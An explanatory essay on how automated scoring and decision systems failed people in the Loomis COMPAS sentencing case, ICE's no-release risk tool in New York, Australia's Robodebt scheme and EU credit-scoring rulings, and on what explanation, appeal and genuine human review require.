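Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected to a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report that included a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to compare the person with a similar group, and gives separate scores from one to ten for the risk of reoffending before trial, the general risk of reoffending and the risk of violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and imposed sentences that included six years of confinement.

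Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret and wouldn't disclose how it weighed each factor. Loomis argued that this kept him from checking whether the scores were accurate, even though defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information. He also objected that the scores described a group instead of him, and that they took his sex into account. His expert witness pointed out that the judge didn't know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

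The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The vote was 7–0, with two concurring opinions, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). Earlier rulings had stopped judges from relying on information that a defendant had no chance to answer, but Loomis had the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about matters such as his 12 previous arrests. He could correct a wrong answer or offer other evidence that the scores were too high. The court also accepted that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a program that ignored sex would misjudge both.

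This deals with false information about Loomis but not with a faulty method. If the program gave arrests twice the weight they deserved, he could confirm that he had been arrested 12 times, but neither he nor the judge could discover the mistake.

The court did limit how judges may use the scores. They can help a judge to set the conditions of probation or to find low-risk offenders who don't need prison. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they can't be the determining factor in whether a person could live safely under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing the scores has to warn that:

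- the company keeps its method secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- nobody has validated the program on Wisconsin's population
- some studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- its designers did not intend it for sentencing.

Loomis's own sentence is hard to reconcile with these limits, because the judge had mentioned the assessment when refusing probation. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin relied on the judge's later statement that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. The judge may well have been right, but people are bad at judging what they would have decided without something they had already read. If the scores made no difference, the sentencing court also had little reason to see them.

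A law review article, *Algorithmic Injustice*, argues that the ruling failed to protect defendants' right to due process. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to consider the method's secrecy and its use of sex as a factor. The Court declined in June 2017, which left the ruling in force in Wisconsin without endorsing it for other states. The same year, in *State v. Walls*, a Kansas appeals court held that a defendant was entitled to see the full risk assessment used to set his probation conditions. This let him check the answers in it, roughly as Loomis already could, but did not establish a general right to examine how a company had built its scoring method.

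### A program that stopped recommending release

Unlike the officials in Loomis's case, the American agency Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was accused, in New York, of tampering with the score. ICE arrests people for alleged immigration offences, and the law requires its officers to decide case by case whether to detain someone before an immigration hearing. Since 2013, they have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help them decide. The program considers factors such as family ties, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE*, and it could originally recommend either detention or release.

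In mid-2017, ICE changed the program so that it could no longer recommend release, according to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*. The agency also made it rate people who had lived in the country for a long time as high risks. The New York Civil Liberties Union learned of the changes by requesting records and then suing for them (NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*). According to figures from the lawsuit that followed in 2020, reported in Daily Kos' *ICE's New York City office forced to stop secretive no-release policy*, from 2013 to June 2017 the New York office released 47 per cent of the people the government considered low risk, and only 4 per cent after that.

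These figures come from the groups that sued, and they don't show how much of the fall the software caused. ICE's leaders could have ordered more detentions and changed the program to match. But the fall is unlikely to be due to a more dangerous group of arrestees, because both figures cover only people the government rated as low risk. If anything, the new settings should have left fewer doubtful cases in that category.

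Suppose an officer arrests a woman who has lived in the Bronx for 20 years with her children. The program recommends detention because somebody ruled out release before the officer met her, but the officer assumes that it has weighed her family ties against the risk that she will flee. A memo telling officers to detain everybody would have plainly conflicted with their duty to consider each person, but the program made the same policy look like thousands of separate assessments. The policy also failed the requirement of publicity, since neither the woman nor her lawyer could know that the result was fixed.

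A federal court ordered the office to set the policy aside and return to individual decisions (UCLA COVID Behind Bars' *Velesaca v. Decker*). The plaintiffs later accused ICE of refusing to stop using the altered program, and the two sides settled in 2022. In March 2025, the plaintiffs returned to court, saying that between January 2024 and February 2025 the office had released one person and offered bond to none, a detention rate of 99.8 per cent, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). That rate implies a total of about 500 people. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports that a judge has since ordered ICE to comply and to accept continued monitoring.

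According to the same page, the office either ignored its assessment tools or manipulated the data. Restoring the original program would not have been enough, because officials who want to detain everyone can still do so if nobody makes them follow the program's recommendations or explain why they didn't.

### Debts that people did not owe

Australia's Robodebt scheme used only simple arithmetic to accuse hundreds of thousands of people of owing money. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services took people's earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over a period, often the whole year. If the result was higher than the income someone had reported while on benefits, and they couldn't explain the difference, the system treated them as overpaid. But by law, benefits depended on what a person actually earned each fortnight.

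Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13, when they earn nothing. Averaging gives them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 (these rates are invented). The person was entitled to the full A$600 while out of work, but the averaged income would entitle them to only A$200. The system calculates 13 overpayments of A$400 and bills the person for A$5,200 that they don't owe. The 10 per cent penalty that the department often added would bring the bill to A$5,720.

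Deanna Amato's case was very similar. She told the inquiry into the robodebt scheme that she had worked full-time for the first half of a tax year and then claimed a student benefit (The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*). The department claimed A$2,754 from her. It wrote to an old address, then seized her tax refund before she knew about the debt, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Deanna Amato's robo-debt case* (2019).

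Her uneven income was typical. The article in The Conversation summarises an expert report on people who received benefits between 2010 and 2019. Among those with earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of people on youth payments and about 5 per cent of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year. Averaging was therefore bound to misstate most people's fortnightly income, though it didn't always produce a false debt.

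The department had compared tax and benefit records for years, but it had treated differences only as a reason to investigate. Staff examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the department planned to check 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with as little staff involvement as possible. According to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), people who received the letters had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The designers left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the pilots, only about 40 per cent made contact. The debt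 notices didn't explain how the debt had been calculated.

### How the scheme survived for four years

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income might not be consistent with the law. Officials then told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. Parliament had told officials to use actual fortnightly income, and they replaced that rule with averaging. Albania's Constitutional Court later said that a technological tool can't create public powers, and Robodebt shows how officials can behave as if a tool had created them.

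People could appeal to a tribunal, and some won because its members found that an average couldn't prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the decisions, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish them. In 2018, a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but the department that had asked for the advice never had it finalised. When another recipient, Madeleine Masterton, went to the Federal Court in 2019, officials recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling.

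The government conceded Amato's case that November. The court said in its order that there was no evidence to support the assumption that she had earned the same amount every fortnight, The Canberra Times reported. In all, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Federal Court of Australia gave these figures in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), where it approved a first settlement of A$112 million on top of refunds.

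The judge in 2021 thought that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but found little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to assume a blunder rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that could compel witnesses and documents, had much more evidence, including more than 958,000 documents from the government and testimony from 115 witnesses. Its July 2023 report described dishonesty and collusion to hide the lack of a legal basis, and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

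Claimants used the new documents to reopen the case. In June 2026, the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation (Federal Court of Australia, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). About 125,000 people had registered to claim, according to The New Daily (2026). Many can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, which could pay much more but possibly not until July 2028. The settlement also covers some people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died partly because of a Robodebt claim. Because the government settled, no trial decided whether officials had knowingly abused their powers.

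The anti-corruption agency investigated six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, and published its findings in March 2026 (National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026)). It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The agency did not refer either for prosecution, because key admissions made during its investigation can't be used in criminal proceedings (National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford*).

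The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review and a plain explanation of the process, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that recent reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such disasters. The inquiry's evidence gives this view some support. Lawyers and tribunal members had explained what was wrong with income averaging, but ministers wanted savings and officials wanted to provide them.

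### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

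A company might try to avoid all this by splitting the decision in two, which was the issue in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) at the Court of Justice of the European Union. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders made the decisions. The court still counted a score that lenders rely on heavily as a decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

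The ruling depends on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. It is less clear how the ruling would apply if banks refused only 60 per cent of applicants with low scores. Still, the judges considered how lenders actually used the score. The Wisconsin court told judges not to let a score determine certain questions, but largely accepted one judge's statement that it had not.

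In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in which a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The ruling entitles a phone customer in Vienna to more information about a credit check than Loomis could get about the score the judge had at his sentencing.

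### Whether human reviewers really review

Because Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, a company may be able to avoid it by adding a human reviewer. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this in 2023, when drivers challenged Uber's decisions to remove them from its platform for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found that for several drivers this involvement was little more than symbolic, and it treated their removals as automated decisions.

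Other evidence shows that people can review a recommendation properly. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where staff had, for a time, seen some incorrect risk scores because of a technical fault. They were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They also had information from the caller and other records, so they didn't have to rely on the score.

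Reviewers can also give a program too little weight. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider risk scores in bail decisions, partly to increase releases. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the rise in releases was small and faded as judges returned to their old habits.

How often reviewers disagree with a program is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of how well they check it. In guidance quoted in the Loomis case, Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with risk assessments in about 10 per cent of cases. An office that never disagreed might have careless staff or an excellent program. A better test would be to insert 20 recommendations known to be wrong among 400 real ones, count how many the staff catch, and correct the rest before they affect anyone. The staff would also need enough time and information to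 catch the errors, which an ICE officer who saw only the recommendation would not have had.

Even a careful reviewer may have too little power. The members of the Australian tribunal understood the problem with averaging and said so. But each could set aside only the debt under review, while the department sent up to 20,000 new letters a week.

### What would remain if the software made no errors

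These four systems failed people, or were accused of failing them, in different ways.

| System | Law | Accuracy | Explanation | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS in Loomis's case | Lawful within limits | Not validated in Wisconsin | Weights secret | He could dispute the answers but not the method |
| ICE's risk assessment | Court ordered individual decisions | Could not recommend release, even for low-risk people | Change hidden until a records request | Plaintiffs had to return to court to enforce the settlement |
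| Robodebt | No legal basis for debts based only on averaging | Averages rarely matched real incomes | Notices didn't show the calculation | Tribunal helped individuals but didn't stop the scheme |
| SCHUFA | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Not the issue before the court | Factors and weights secret | Regulator rejected the woman's complaint |

Much of the harm in Robodebt came from software working as officials had designed it. The software had faults, such as counting some earnings twice, but without them it would still have treated an average as proof of a debt. ICE's program also followed its new settings, so fixing every bug in both systems would have left the main injustice in place.

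If Robodebt had used each person's actual income for every fortnight and made no errors, it would have claimed only real overpayments. That would have removed both the false debts and the main legal objection. But the department would still have needed evidence that someone had failed to report a change in income before it could charge the penalty. Someone who owed A$3,000 would still have needed to know why, and to have someone to tell if repaying it at once would mean missing the rent.

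Perfect accuracy is harder to define for a risk score. A score may correctly show that 60 in 100 people like Loomis will reoffend without showing whether Loomis is one of them. Even a program that could predict whether he will reoffend would not determine what sentence he should get because, as the Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted, sentences also serve purposes such as retribution. The court quoted scholars who warned against using risk to give people longer sentences than they morally deserve.

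The other failures could have remained even if the scheme had been lawful. Australia's parliament could have made the debts lawful by changing the law to allow averaging, even for past years. The government would still have been taking back help that people had received when they had no income, and many philosophers would say that even an elected parliament has no right to do that.

Explanation and appeal would matter even if the software were perfect, because the people affected could not otherwise know it was perfect. The Ombudsman reported in 2017 that Robodebt's rules accurately captured the legal requirements, and ministers quoted the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

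### Why court cases are a poor sample

People rarely sue over a benefit that arrives on time or a debt they agree they owe. If governments ran 1,000 automated systems and the ten that failed badly all ended up in court, someone who read only the judgments would find a failure every time, although 99 per cent of the systems had not failed badly. The cases in this section can therefore show how automated systems go wrong, but not how often. They also can't show whether unaided officials, who also lose files, misread the law and detain people unfairly, would have done better.

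Court cases miss many failures too. Amato didn't know about her debt until the government had taken her refund, and someone with less time or no lawyer might not have tried to get the money back. ICE's change to its program could have stayed secret if nobody had asked for the records. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Australia consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body could check a random sample, including decisions nobody had challenged, and compare them with similar decisions made by staff alone.
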